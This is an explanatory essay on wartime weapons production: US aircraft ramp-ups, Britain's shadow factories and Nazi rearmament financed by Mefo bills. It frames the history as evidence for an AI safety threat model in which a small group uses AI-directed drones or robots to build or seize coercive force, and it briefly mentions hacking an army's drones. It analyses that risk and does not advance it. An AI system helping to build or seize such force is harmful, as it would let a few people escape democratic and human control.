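# How fast industrial economies have built weapons and drones in wartime, and what that implies for AI-directed force

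## How the speed of weapons production is measured

The speed of weapons production is how quickly a country's factories go from making few or none of a weapon to making it in bulk. Much of what historians and economists know about it comes from the Second World War, when several governments rebuilt their industries around arms within a few years. The war in Ukraine has added new cases since 2022, especially in drones.

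The speed of weapons production also matters in AI safety, the study of how advanced AI systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Coercive force, meaning armed people or machines that can compel others to obey, has always depended on soldiers willing to serve. AI systems that fly drones or steer robots could replace many of those soldiers, and Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that a small group might then build a force of its own. But someone must still make the weapons. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, points out that software copies almost instantly, while every robot needs physical components and a factory to assemble them. The question here is how long build-out takes. Build-out means manufacturing a new force, as opposed to taking control of an existing one (by hacking into an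 army's drones, for example).

### From the decision to mass production

A weapon goes through roughly six phases on its way to mass production. Someone with money and authority decides to acquire it. Engineers design it, test a prototype and prepare the detailed drawings that a factory works from. Builders put up or clear a plant, and toolmakers equip it with machines and jigs, the frames that hold a part in position while a worker drills or joins it. The plant then finishes its first unit. Output grows from month to month until it reaches a plateau, because the plant is at capacity or the customer wants no more. The phases overlap, since a firm in a hurry will order tools before the drawings are final.

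The ramp is the rise in output from the first units to sustained mass production. Lead time runs from the decision to produce a weapon to either the first unit or the planned rate of output. These two endpoints can be years apart, so a statement that a country "took two years" to produce a weapon means little unless the reader knows which one it refers to.

*The Production Record*, a chapter in a history of the US Army Air Forces, gives dates for twelve American warplanes of the Second World War. It takes the 500th aircraft that the military accepted as the point where quantity production was well under way. Five of the twelve show the range:

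| Aircraft | Design begins | First production aircraft | 500th accepted | Design to first | First to 500th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-40 fighter | March 1937 | May 1940 | November 1940 | 38 months | 6 months |
| P-38 fighter | June 1937 | September 1940 | April 1942 | 39 months | 19 months |
| B-24 heavy bomber | September 1938 | June 1941 | June 1942 | 33 months | 12 months |
| P-51 fighter | May 1940 | August 1941 | May 1942 | 15 months | 9 months |
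| B-29 heavy bomber | June 1940 | July 1943 | July 1944 | 37 months | 12 months |

In each of these cases, the wait for the first production aircraft was longer than the time from the first to the 500th. Those 500 were a small share of the eventual total, since by August 1945 the military had accepted more than 18,000 B-24s and more than 14,000 P-51s.

The date from which production is timed matters just as much. The B-17 bomber took seven and three-quarter years from the start of design to the 500th aircraft, but only 22 months from the June 1940 contract, the first for more than 25 aircraft. Much of the longer period was due to a lack of orders, and the design work was long finished by 1940. Urgency did shorten the time from design to production somewhat. Excluding the B-17, the six aircraft begun before 1939 averaged about four and a quarter years from the start of design to the 500th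 acceptance, and the five begun later averaged about three.

Building the factory can alone account for a large part of the wait. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China if spending is unlimited, and two years or more in most Western countries.

Even a finished factory does not start at full speed. *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up*, a mathematical study of how firms manage this period, attributes the low early output to a poorly understood production process. The line runs slowly and many units are defective, and running it faster produces more defects. Managers can find the faults by experimenting, but each experiment uses machine time that could have gone into making sellable units. A manager under orders to deliver this month therefore has a reason to skip the experiments that would raise output next quarter.

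### Annual multiplier and doubling time

To compare a tank programme of 1941 with a drone programme of 2023, one needs a measure of growth that does not depend on the size of either. The annual multiplier, written g, is one year's output divided by the previous year's. Over several years the average multiplier is

g = (final output / starting output)^(1/n)

where n is the number of years between the two. Suppose a country makes 10,000 drones in one year and 80,000 in the third year after it (the figures are invented). Output has grown eightfold in three years, and the cube root of 8 is 2, so g = 2.

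The doubling time restates the same growth in months. If output after t years is the starting output times g^t, it has doubled when g^t = 2, which gives t = ln 2 / ln g years, or

doubling time = 12 × ln 2 / ln g months

If output grows by a factor of g each year, it doubles in 12 months when g = 2, in 6 months when g = 4, and in a little over three years when g = 1.25. At g = 1, output is flat and never doubles.

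American military aircraft production, from the totals in *The Production Record*, shows how quickly these numbers change during one mobilisation:

| Year | Aircraft accepted | Annual multiplier | Doubling time | Multiplier by airframe weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,028 | – | – | – |
| 1941 | 19,433 | 3.2 | 7 months | 3.7 |
| 1942 | 47,836 | 2.5 | 9 months | 3.5 |
| 1943 | 85,898 | 1.8 | 14 months | 2.4 |
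| 1944 | 96,318 | 1.1 | 73 months | 1.5 |

No single growth rate describes the programme. Projecting the 1941 rate forward would have given more than 600,000 aircraft in 1944. Growth was low in 1944 partly because the government chose to start cutting its requirements after March.

Annual totals also lag behind the current rate of production. In December 1941 American plants were building aircraft at a rate of 29,000 a year, 50% more than the total for 1941. When output is rising this steeply, a year's total reflects the rate of production around midsummer.

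Denain and Rivière compare growth before and after a sudden jump in demand. For American fighter planes in the Second World War, they find that the annual multiplier rose from 1.25 to 2.8, which cut the doubling time from about 37 months to about 8. They summarise their most comparable cases as an acceleration of 1.4 to 2.2 times. This figure is the later multiplier divided by the earlier one, but readers easily mistake it for an annual multiplier. An industry that was already doubling its output every year and then accelerated by a factor of 1.5 would triple its output every year.

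### Wright's law

Factories get better at making a thing as they make more of it. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who later headed American aircraft production, noticed a regularity in the cost of aeroplanes: each doubling of cumulative output, meaning all the units made so far, cut the cost of a unit by about the same percentage. Way, Lafond and colleagues (2017), in *Wright meets Markowitz*, give the standard form, which for a first unit costing c₁ becomes

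c(z) = c₁ × z^(−α)

Here z is cumulative output and α is a constant for each product. Cost can be measured in money or in hours of labour. Each time cumulative output doubles, cost falls by a fraction 1 − 2^(−α), known as the learning rate. Most published learning rates lie between 5 and 40 per cent, according to a survey cited by Way and colleagues, though the long-run rates for minerals and fossil fuels are close to zero.

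If the first unit of a hypothetical drone takes 100 hours of work and the learning rate is 20 per cent (α ≈ 0.32), the second unit takes 80 hours, the fourth 64 and the eighth about 51. The thousandth takes about 11 hours and the eight-thousandth between 5 and 6, so a workforce of constant size could nearly double its monthly output over those 7,000 drones. Faster growth has to come from more workers, more machines or better ones.

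Real savings could be this large. At Boeing's Seattle plant, a B-17 airframe took 35,400 man-hours in January 1943 and 18,600 a year later, according to *The Production Record*.

It is hard to establish whether experience itself causes the savings. In ordinary markets, lower prices attract more buyers, so falling costs may be raising output rather than the reverse. Production and general technical progress also tend to grow together, so their effects are hard to separate. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used the American war effort to get around both problems. Military need determined what the government bought much more than price did, and output rose and fell too abruptly to follow the steady passage of time. Ford built its first M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and reached a peak of 400 a month that September. Production had dropped sharply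 by the following spring, yet the labour per car kept falling more or less throughout.

Lafond and colleagues studied three sets of wartime data, one covering 523 products, and attribute the fall in costs about equally to experience with the particular product and to a general trend over time. This is decent evidence that large orders make weapons cheaper to build. It also means that a simple Wright's-law curve may overstate the effect of experience, because some of the improvement would have come anyway. The effect of experience varied widely between products and was weak for some. It is also unclear from the data what "experience" consisted of, which could be workers' skill or research that happened to grow along with output. Earlier work on wartime Liberty ships, which Lafond and colleagues review, attributed most of the gain to additional capital equipment.

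The law gives only rough forecasts. *Projecting Future Costs with Improvement Curves* (Johnstone, 2022) quotes a finding that predictions of labour hours for later batches miss by about 25 per cent in either direction even under optimal conditions, mainly because the real curve often bends.

### Targets, orders, capacity and deliveries

Accounts of weapons production use "output" to mean four different quantities. A target is what a government or firm wants to make. An order is a contract to buy. Capacity is what factories could make if fully funded and supplied. Deliveries are finished weapons that the customer has received, and only these give a measured growth rate.

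Targets may be ambitious on purpose. In July 1941 Winston Churchill told the UK Parliament that the munitions scheme he had drawn up for the War Cabinet set "the highest reasonable target at which we ought to aim". Such a target is a sensible way to push an industry but a poor basis for predicting its output, which can be far lower. Denain and Rivière put the current output of RoboFab, a factory for humanoid robots, at 150 to 500 a year, against a stated target of 10,000. Orders mislead in a similar way. The National Archives describe a lingering controversy over how well Britain's Ministry of Munitions, which ran arms supply in the First World War, delivered ammunition during its first year.

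Delivery figures also have a weakness, because they include weapons that may not be usable. *The Production Record* describes how American aircraft makers before Pearl Harbor sometimes kept to their schedules by neglecting spare parts. In May 1941 one fighter group reported 30 per cent of its aircraft out of action for lack of spares. By that summer the Air Corps was using about a fifth of its new aircraft to supply parts, although the delivery figures still counted all of them.

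Counting units also treats a trainer and a heavy bomber as equal. American aircraft output grew 16-fold by number between 1940 and 1944, but 45-fold by weight. In Germany, the unit count overstated growth. The number of aircraft built rose by just under 60 per cent from 1943 to 1944, but their total weight rose by only 23 per cent, because factories had shifted towards small fighters. Drone counts have the same problem. An FPV drone, a small, cheap craft that a pilot flies through a live video feed, counts as one unit, and so does a one-way attack drone such as the Shahed-136, which flies much farther and is destroyed when it hits its target.

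Growth looks faster when production starts from a small number. American heavy bomber production rose from 313 in 1941 to 2,576 in 1942, a multiplier of 8.2. The next year's multiplier was only 3.7, but annual production rose by 6,909 bombers, compared with 2,263 the year before. Denain and Rivière give the same warning about humanoid robots, whose output was doubling every six months but had reached only about 16,000 in 2025. They regard the ten-month doubling time of four-legged robots, of which about 81,000 were made that year, as the more reliable guide.

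The reliability of production figures also depends on who supplies them. In November 1940 the United Press Association reported that Arthur Greenwood, a British minister, had told the House of Commons that output of war equipment had more than trebled in 15 months. An exact trebling would mean an annual multiplier of 2.4 and a doubling time of between nine and ten months. But a trebling could be a rise from 100 guns to 300 or from 10,000 to 30,000, and Greenwood was speaking for a government under air attack, which had every reason to sound confident. *The Production Record* had no official statistics for Soviet aircraft and relied on a 1946 speech in which Stalin spoke of 40,000 a year.

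Explanations of production delays need the same caution as the totals. In March 1943 Charles E. Wilson, chairman of the American Aircraft Production Board, blamed a lag in production mainly on poor management in the aircraft companies. The companies blamed shortages of materials, particularly aluminium. Their largest customer, the Army Air Forces, agreed with them.

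## Britain's shadow factories, 1935–1940

Between 1936 and 1940 the British government paid for new aircraft and engine factories and asked private companies, many of them car makers, to manage them. These shadow factories are an example of latent capacity, meaning plant, tooling and trained staff prepared before they are needed. The car makers kept their own works and staffed the new plants alongside them, so the shadow factories were not conversions.

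Ritchie's *British Military Aircraft Production, 1935-41* traces the shadow factories to a budget deadline. The Air Ministry, which bought aircraft for the Royal Air Force (RAF), began to rearm in earnest in May 1935 using only the existing aircraft firms, and at the end of that year it planned to do the same for its next programme, Scheme F. The Chief of the Air Staff then pointed out that much of the money would be spent after March 1939, when the programme was supposed to be complete. Officials moved £12 million into earlier years without working out that this would require about 4,000 aircraft in 1937, more than the ministry's senior civil servant thought the industry could make. He proposed using car makers that the government had already earmarked for war work. The ministry built the first shadow factories to meet this peacetime target, though it also saw that they would be useful in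 a war.

State ownership with private management suited both firms and ministers. Forbes (2014) explains in *Democracy at a disadvantage?* that private firms did not want to risk their money on plant that might later stand idle. Ministers believed that private managers would run the factories more efficiently, and apparently that employers would find it easier than the state to close them when orders fell. A fully state-run arms industry would have needed powers over skilled workers and executives that no one in government wanted to take in peacetime. Lord Weir, the industrialist who advised the Air Ministry, wanted a "British compromise solution" that did not copy the dictatorships.

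### How car makers learned to build engines

The ministry had to begin with established designs because a firm new to aircraft needed complete drawings from the start. Austin built the Fairey Battle, a light bomber, and Rootes built the Bristol Blenheim, a faster one. Each firm ran a self-contained airframe factory.

For the Blenheim's engine, the Bristol Mercury, the ministry divided the work among five car companies. The hours are those allotted to each firm's share of an engine:

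| Firm | Share of the Mercury engine | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | Crankshaft, reduction gear, assembly and testing | 676 |
| Standard | Cylinders | 676 |
| Rover | Connecting rods, pistons, valves, cam | 715 |
| Humber | Blower and rear cover, petrol pump | 700 |
| Daimler | Crankcase, oil sump, air intake, rocker gear | 729 |
| Bristol | Assembly and testing | 250 |

The ministry preferred each firm to make one of two large sections of the engine, so that the car industry would learn to build whole engines before a war. The firms replied that this would double the cost of jigs and tools and might cause delay. Colonel Henry Disney, the ministry's head of aircraft production, thought the firms' plan was cumbersome and easy to disrupt by bombing, but his superiors accepted it because they wanted 4,000 engines by April 1939.

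Bristol then taught its methods to the newcomers. It told them how much floor space they needed and which machine tools to buy, and it trained their staff beside its own. As soon as part of a new factory had a usable floor, the firm installed a few machines and began making test engines while builders finished the rest.

The plan was vulnerable because every engine needed a part from every firm. By February 1937 Humber had received 210 of the 3,000 jig and tool drawings it needed. It also had trouble making the blower, which forces air into the engine, and by December its delays were threatening the whole group's output. All the firms reached their planned monthly rate in October 1938, but Humber did not clear its backlog until July 1939.

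The government approved Scheme F in March 1936. By June 1938, 27 months later, the group had delivered a total of 72 engines. Monthly output was 96 in September 1938, about 340 by June 1939 and 747 in June 1940. Output could have risen faster, but in the winter of 1937–38 the ministry had not yet decided on its next order, and Disney unofficially advised the factory managers to slow down to the pace of the slowest firm.

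The cost of shadow engines fell quickly. The first 500 averaged £1,915 each, the next 500 £1,306 and the 500 after that £1,197. Bristol, which had taught the car makers to build the engines, made its own for about £1,490 each, so the car makers' engines were cheaper by the second batch.

### British aircraft output

The totals below come from Ritchie, with the 1940 figures added up from quarterly deliveries. The doubling times refer to the number of aircraft.

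| Year | Military aircraft delivered | Annual multiplier | Doubling time | Multiplier by airframe weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | 893 | – | – | – |
| 1936 | 1,830 | 2.0 | 12 months | 2.0 |
| 1937 | 2,218 | 1.2 | 43 months | 1.7 |
| 1938 | 2,828 | 1.3 | 34 months | 1.5 |
| 1939 | 7,940 | 2.8 | 8 months | 2.9 |
| 1940 | 15,049 | 1.9 | 13 months | 2.0 |

Over the five years output grew 17-fold, an average multiplier of 1.8. By weight it grew 31-fold and doubled about every 12 months.

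When aircraft production was slow in 1937 and 1938, the Air Ministry blamed bad management and forced changes on several companies, while the companies complained of official interference. Correlli Barnett, in *The Audit of War*, later traced the shortcomings of wartime aircraft production to the same structural weaknesses that held back British industry after the war. Ritchie attributes the early delays mainly to the industry's move from biplanes to all-metal monoplanes, because its designers could not finish the drawings fast enough. In October 1936 they had 55 experimental designs in hand. By the end of March 1938 Supermarine, which designed the Spitfire fighter, had built 35 fuselages but had received only four sets of wings from its subcontractors. If Ritchie is right, extra workers or machine tools would have produced few additional modern aircraft in those years.

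The timing favours Ritchie's explanation. Once the main designs had settled in 1938, largely the same firms nearly tripled their output in a year, using previously underused floor space. Better methods also helped, including some that the ministry had pressed for, so management played some part. David Edgerton goes further than Ritchie in rejecting the story of decline. Forbes reports that he describes Britain as a state organised for war and its mobilisation as exceptional.

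The outbreak of war did not speed up aircraft production as quickly as planners had expected. A pre-war plan assumed 1,413 aircraft in March 1940, according to figures Ritchie takes from M. M. Postan's official history, *British War Production*. The factories delivered 860. Shaped lengths of aluminium alloy were so scarce that the industry almost stopped hiring between January and March. The RAF was also short of spare parts, which firms had to make in place of some complete aircraft.

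### Castle Bromwich

In 1938, after Germany annexed Austria, the government approved a larger programme and began to plan factories for war. The Nuffield organisation, one of the country's largest car makers, agreed to manage a Spitfire plant at Castle Bromwich, near Birmingham, with a capacity of 240 aircraft a month. Two years later the plant had delivered almost nothing, and it made only about ten Spitfires from April to June 1940.

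On 20 May 1940 Lord Beaverbrook, head of the new Ministry of Aircraft Production, told Vickers-Armstrong, Supermarine's parent company, to take over the factory. Vickers found the tooling incomplete. Many parts needed precision machining, but the plant lacked both the equipment and the staff to do it. The plant also had too few jigs for assembling wings, so Vickers ordered 24 more. The system for moving work through the machine department had broken down completely. The new managers brought in Joseph Lucas, an equipment maker, to reorganise it, and the department was working efficiently by July.

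This account rests largely on the papers of Vickers, which had an interest in describing a mess. Beaverbrook probably acted on the advice of Sir Charles Craven, who had run Vickers-Armstrong until that spring. Ritchie allows that Nuffield may already have solved many of the early problems by May, but he notes that output rose significantly after the change:

| Average Spitfires a month, 1940 | July–September | October–December |
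|---|---|---|
| Supermarine, Southampton | 121 | 59 |
| Castle Bromwich | 39 | 76 |

At the end of the year the factory was still making less than a third of its planned 240. Fear of air raids also slowed production. In August its managers estimated that the night shift was at most 60 per cent as efficient as the day shift.

The Rootes factory's record suggests that letting a car company build aircraft was not the mistake. Rootes received less help from Bristol than it expected and did most of the production planning itself, yet it still built Blenheims in quantity. But the Spitfire was harder to make. Its curved wing was designed for strength, low weight and speed at the expense of easy production, and experienced subcontractors had already struggled with it.

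A plant could start production much faster when the designer's own company managed it, as Vickers did at Chester. In late September 1938, the ministry approached Vickers about expanding production of its Wellington bomber. The Chester plant assembled its first aircraft in the last months of 1939 and completed 489 in its first year of production, compared with 203 in the first year at the main Vickers works in Weybridge. But Chester had an easier job than Castle Bromwich because it mostly assembled parts from Weybridge and subcontractors.

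Castle Bromwich did eventually prove worth building. German bombers hit Supermarine's Southampton works on 26 September 1940, and the raid and its aftermath roughly halved output there over the next six months. By then Castle Bromwich was also making Spitfires, and in the last quarter of 1940 it made more than Supermarine. By 1944 it needed about half as many workers as Supermarine for each Spitfire it made per month. It had the advantage of long runs of a single version, while Supermarine had to introduce each new one.

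### How much of the 1940 output came from shadow plants

How fast Britain's shadow factories built weapons depends on which plants are counted. *Shadow factories, shallow skills?*, a study of work in the wartime aircraft industry, notes that people used the term both for plants run by outside companies and for duplicate plants under the designer's own control.

In 1939 Austin and Rootes delivered 970 aircraft, 12 per cent of the national total. National output rose by 5,112 aircraft that year, so even if all 970 were additional, the two firms accounted for less than a fifth of the increase, and the established aircraft industry built most of the rest.

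The plants' share of 1940 output can only be estimated roughly. Castle Bromwich made about 355 Spitfires that year, or about 2 per cent of all British aircraft, and Chester's first year of Wellington production was about 3 per cent. If Austin and Rootes kept their 1939 share, the four plants together made between a sixth and a fifth of British aircraft in 1940.

The car makers contributed more to engine production. In June 1940 they built 747 engines, about a third of the national monthly rate. But these were Bristol engines, used in Blenheims and several other types of aircraft. The Spitfires and Hurricanes that fought in the Battle of Britain that summer used the Merlin, which Rolls-Royce built itself at Derby and at a new factory in Crewe.

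Preparation still made a difference, because the government had paid for Crewe too. From 1938 it financed buildings and machinery for the aircraft firms as well as the car makers. Ritchie finds that state money increased the main airframe firms' productive floor space by 140 per cent between August 1938 and June 1940. The claim that preparation sped up production is therefore well supported for state-funded capacity in general, but less so for the car makers' factories.

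Some of the speed in 1940 came from other sources. By March 1940 subcontractors employed 27 per cent of airframe workers. Adapting an ordinary engineering works cost less than a sixth as much per square foot as building a new aircraft factory. Ritchie estimates that the extra subcontracting since 1938 may have raised output by as much as 17 per cent. During the Battle of Britain the industry also used up its stocks of materials and made far fewer spare parts, so the surge could not last. Deliveries fell from 4,607 aircraft in the third quarter to 4,110 in the fourth, although bombing, shorter working hours and a planned shift to heavier aircraft also contributed.

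### The price of being ready

The Air Ministry approved about £11 million of capital spending on shadow factories between March 1936 and December 1938. When the aim changed from completing a peacetime programme to preparing for war, officials approved more than £70 million for aircraft factories and their suppliers between the summer of 1938 and December 1939. Costs also depended on how much skilled labour was available to a plant. The Crewe factory cost £2 million for a planned 303 engines a month. A Rolls-Royce plant in Glasgow cost £5 million for 400 because it was designed for unskilled workers and needed more specialised machinery.

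Preparing early meant guessing which weapons would be needed. The Battle bomber was obsolete by the time Austin began producing it in 1938, and the firm had spent heavily on tooling to build only about 1,000 aircraft. The factories also needed enough orders to keep trained staff employed. In January 1939, Rover's managers warned that the ministry's schedules would force them to dismiss many employees, at a plant the country would need at full capacity within the year.

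The lead times from decision to first output, and what each plant achieved later, were as follows:

| Plant | Product | Decision | First output | Later output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five car makers and Bristol | Mercury engine | March 1936 | By June 1938 | 747 a month in June 1940 |
| Austin and Rootes | Battle and Blenheim | 1936 | 1938 | 970 aircraft in 1939 |
| Nuffield, later Vickers | Spitfire | 1938 | Spring 1940 | 76 a month in late 1940 |
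| Vickers, Chester | Wellington | Autumn 1938 | Late 1939 | 489 in the first year |

A new plant therefore took one to two years, or slightly more, to deliver anything, and longer to deliver in bulk. The engine group took more than four years from the decision to reach the June 1940 rate, partly because it lacked orders. In 1938 the ministry set out to create capacity for 2,000 aircraft a month by the end of 1941. British factories delivered about 1,780 a month in the last three months of that year.

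## German rearmament after the Nazi seizure of power, 1933–1939

Unlike Britain, which rearmed under a settled government, Germany rearmed under a new regime that had taken control of the state before it built weapons in large numbers. This bears on the AI question because it suggests that a group can seize a country without first manufacturing the force to do it.

### Control of the state came first

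In January 1933, conservative politicians persuaded President Paul von Hindenburg to appoint Adolf Hitler chancellor of a coalition government. Hitler's National Socialist (Nazi) party was the largest in parliament but had no majority. His government then used the police it had inherited and the party's militias to break its opponents.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 January 1933 | Hindenburg appoints Hitler chancellor |
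| 8 February 1933 | Hitler tells his ministers to put rearmament first for five years |
| 22 February 1933 | Hermann Göring, who controls the Prussian police, enrols about 50,000 militiamen as auxiliaries |
| 28 February 1933 | Hindenburg suspends civil liberties after a fire in the parliament building |
| 23 March 1933 | Parliament lets the cabinet make laws without it |
| 27 April 1933 | The government creates an air ministry under Göring |
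| 14 July 1933 | A new law bans all other parties |
| 2 August 1934 | Hindenburg dies, and soldiers swear an oath to Hitler personally |
| 16 March 1935 | Hitler announces conscription and an army of 36 divisions |
| 9 September 1936 | Hitler proclaims the Four Year Plan |

In early 1933 the Nazis relied on the police and the SA, the party's street-fighting militia of more than 400,000 members. The army, which the Treaty of Versailles limited to 100,000 men, did not intervene. German factories built 368 aircraft that year, none of them combat types. Fighters and bombers did not arrive in any number until 1934, after the other political parties had ceased to exist.

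Germany decided to rearm early. *Bombers and Bread* (Chambon 2026), a study of air force suppliers, quotes Hitler telling ministers in February 1933 to judge every public job-creation scheme by whether it was necessary for rearmament. The army grew more slowly than this early decision suggests. The 36 divisions announced in 1935 meant about 550,000 men. When Germany mobilised in 1939, the army had about 3.7 million, most of them newly called up.

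### Aircraft output and military spending

HyperWar Foundation's *Development of German Air Power, 1933–34* reproduces a series of aircraft figures compiled in 1945 by the US Strategic Bombing Survey, an official American study of the air war. The spending shares below come from a separate estimate and are percentages of gross national product, roughly the value of everything the economy produced in a year.

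| Year | Aircraft built | Combat types | Annual multiplier | Doubling time | Military spending, % of GNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 | 368 | 0 | – | – | 3 |
| 1934 | 1,968 | 840 | 5.3 | 5 months | 6 |
| 1935 | 3,183 | 1,823 | 1.6 | 17 months | 8 |
| 1936 | 5,112 | 2,530 | 1.6 | 18 months | 13 |
| 1937 | 5,606 | 2,651 | 1.1 | 90 months | 13 |
| 1938 | 5,235 | 3,350 | 0.9 | output fell | 17 |
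| 1939 | 8,295 | 4,733 | 1.6 | 18 months | 23 |

(The printed source has 2,561 combat aircraft for 1937, apparently with two digits swapped, since the year's total requires 2,651.)

German aircraft output grew about 23-fold between 1933 and 1939, or by an average factor of 1.7 a year. Much of that growth reflects the tiny starting figure. From 1934, output grew by an average factor of only 1.3 a year and took about 29 months to double. Britain began later, and its output grew by an average factor of 1.8 a year between 1935 and 1940. It almost matched German output in 1939 and built about 40 per cent more aircraft than Germany in 1940.

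Total German aircraft output rose by only 2 per cent between 1936 and 1938, partly because factories shifted from trainers, transports and other types to combat aircraft. Output of combat aircraft rose by about a third, while output of the other types fell by more than a quarter. But even combat output grew by only about 15 per cent a year, after more than doubling in 1935.

The early growth was easier because much of the economy was idle. In FRED's *Index of Production for Germany*, where 1928 is 100, industrial output was 58 in 1932 and passed its old peak only in 1936, at 108. Aircraft firms could hire from some six million unemployed people. Chambon finds that military spending reduced unemployment most in the early years and that the effect faded after 1936, when Germany reached full employment. Aircraft growth stalled at almost the same time.

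The aircraft industry grew mainly by adding workers. Their number rose from 14,811 in December 1933 to 126,656 at the end of 1937, according to official surveys that Chambon found in the archives. Together with the production series, the surveys imply about 40 aircraft per thousand workers in 1934 and 44 in 1937. Productivity rose by more than this because the later aircraft were larger and more complicated, but the figures show little sign of the steep savings that Wright's law would suggest for a tenfold or larger rise in cumulative output.

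The spending figures are less reliable than the aircraft counts because officials tried to hide them. Chambon, using Michiyoshi Oshima's reconstruction of the budget, reports that military spending as a share of national income rose 22-fold between 1933 and 1938, while the table shows a five- to sixfold rise. The two estimates probably count different things and use different starting levels. By either estimate, the effort was extraordinary for peacetime. By comparison, Britain spent about 8 per cent of its national product on arms in 1938.

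### Mefo bills

Hjalmar Schacht, president of the Reichsbank (Germany's central bank), found a way to pay for weapons without showing the cost in the budget. The law limited how much the bank could lend to the state. Haas, Reimer and colleagues describe how five large companies set up a shell company, the Metallurgische Forschungsgesellschaft (Mefo), with one million Reichsmarks in capital. Staff from the Reichsbank and the military ran it.

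An arms maker that delivered an order received a Mefo bill, a written promise to pay in three months. It could exchange the bill for cash at the Reichsbank or deposit it with a commercial bank. Banks accepted the bills because the state guaranteed them. Holders usually got extensions, which could run to five years. Although the bills were formally debts between private companies, the central bank was in practice creating money for the armed forces.

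Prosecutors at Nuremberg said that Mefo had issued 12 billion Reichsmarks of bills by April 1938, when the government stopped using them because it no longer needed to conceal rearmament (transcript on the history site PHDN, 1945). It is less clear how much of the build-up the bills financed. German History in Documents and Images, an online archive, puts their share at about half of weapons purchases from 1934 to 1936, while Oshima puts it at 60 to 70 per cent of all military spending from 1934 to 1937. Oshima's figure looks high, because 12 billion Reichsmarks is only a little over a third of total military spending in those four years, based on the estimate in the table.

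The regime also held down private spending. It banned trade unions, controlled wages and prices, and restricted dividends, which left savers few alternatives to government debt. Ritschl (2002), in *Deficit spending in the Nazi recovery, 1933–1938*, concludes that the government deliberately crowded out private demand to sustain rearmament, and that military spending had already overtaken spending on civilian job creation in 1934.

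### Why growth stalled

Germany could pay domestic arms manufacturers with Mefo bills, but it needed foreign currency to buy imports such as Swedish iron ore. It imported much of its iron ore, copper, rubber and oil, and could earn that currency only by exporting. Arms production used up imported materials and took steel and skilled workers away from exporting firms, yet almost none of the weapons were sold abroad.

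Recovery added to the strain, because people with jobs ate more and German farms could not meet the demand. The government relied on exchange controls dating from the 1931 banking crisis and on bilateral trade deals, rather than devaluing the currency to make exports cheaper. Schacht, who also became economics minister in August 1934, brought nearly all foreign trade under state control, and a secret law of May 1935, quoted in another trial document on PHDN, let him override existing laws to prepare the economy for war. The Reichsbank's reserves still stayed critically low.

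In August 1936 Hitler dealt with the shortage in a secret memorandum, translated as *Hitler's Confidential Memo on Autarky (August 1936)*. He accepted that Germany could not feed itself and was unlikely to export much more. He also ruled out moving currency from raw materials to food, or slowing rearmament to build up stocks of metal. His long-term answer was to conquer territory. Until then Germany was to make everything it could at home, whatever the cost:

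- Synthetic fuel production was to be complete within 18 months.
- Synthetic rubber was to go into mass production, and Hitler dismissed the objection that the processes were not ready.
- Blast furnaces were to use German iron ore with 26 per cent iron in place of Swedish ore with 45 per cent. At those grades a tonne of iron takes nearly four tonnes of German ore, against a little over two of Swedish.

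*The Important Decisions under the Hitler Administration in 1936* (Horiuchi, 2012) quotes Hitler's demand that the army be operational and the economy fit for war within four years. If private industry could not do its part, Hitler wrote, the state would do the work alone.

The memorandum became the Four Year Plan. On 18 October 1936 Hitler put Göring in charge of it, with authority over raw materials, imports, labour and prices. Albert Speer, later the armaments minister, recalled Hitler explaining that the economics ministry had not understood him and that business had opposed large-scale plans. The Mazal Library reproduces Speer's statement among the Nuremberg papers.

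The Four Year Plan could not relieve the shortage quickly. Fuel and rubber plants take years to build, and building them uses steel and labour that arms factories also need. From 1937 the government rationed steel as well as foreign currency, so the army, the air force, the navy, exporters and the plan's projects were competing for shares of a fixed supply. Germany was still importing much of its oil when war broke out.

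The armed forces kept asking for more than the economy could supply. The historian Adam Tooze, interviewed by Laurence Rees, calls the army programme of summer 1936 essentially unsustainable and says it would leave Germany by 1939 to choose between slowing down, stopping or going to war. In October 1938 Göring announced another enormous expansion, which aimed for an air force of about 20,000 aircraft. Tooze estimates that this expansion would have taken something like a third of national output in peacetime. Within months the government had to cut arms production. The air force's front-line strength, excluding transports, was 2,847 aircraft in August 1938 and 3,609 when the war began.

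Shortages were probably only part of the reason aircraft production levelled off. German firms were changing to all-metal monoplanes in 1937 and 1938, and Ritchie blames the same change for Britain's early delays. The growth in combat types while total numbers stayed flat also fits this explanation. How much each cause contributed is hard to say, particularly because few detailed German arms statistics survive from before 1938.

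### Pressure on the aircraft firms

Unlike British ministers, the Nazi government was willing to take powers over private firms in peacetime. In 1933 it threatened Hugo Junkers, owner of one of the country's main aircraft companies, with prosecution for treason until he gave up his patents and then a majority of his shares. Sometimes persuasion was enough. In June 1933, according to an unsigned article on the site Weapons and Warfare, the air ministry sent Colonel Albert Kesselring to persuade the manufacturer Ernst Heinkel to build a factory near Rostock for 3,000 workers, and Heinkel agreed.

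State control let the ministry reorganise production around a single aircraft. In mid-1938 Göring set up a programme to mass-produce the Ju 88, a twin-engined Junkers bomber. *Demystifying the German "armament miracle" during World War II* (Budraß, Scherner and Streb, 2005) describes how the programme worked. Junkers built complete aircraft, while other companies specialised in wings, fuselages, tail units or final assembly. The ministry gave Junkers the authority of a state agency, which let it allocate materials and labour to its competitors and direct what they made. In return, Junkers had to teach them its methods, much as Bristol had taught the British car makers. The other firms resented the arrangement at first. Those in the original plan employed more than half of Germany's airframe workers.

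The ministry had also changed how it paid aircraft makers. Under the older contracts a firm received its costs plus a percentage, so it earned more by spending more. From 1937 firms agreed a price in advance and could keep at least part of anything they saved. Budraß and colleagues credit this change, together with the 1938 decision to concentrate on fewer types, with starting the long rise in German aircraft production. Output grew by 58 per cent in 1939, but the Ju 88 entered series production only in September 1938, so the programme can explain only part of that growth.

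### How far Germany had mobilised by 1939

Historians disagree about whether Germany produced so few weapons because it could not make more or because it did not try. The US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded in 1945 that Germany had mobilised only partially before its defeat outside Moscow in December 1941. It held that Hitler expected short campaigns and saw no need for a full war economy. Evidence for this view includes the fact that Germany made fewer weapons than Britain in 1940 and 1941, and that Hitler ordered cuts in arms production in September 1941, when he thought he had beaten the Soviet Union.

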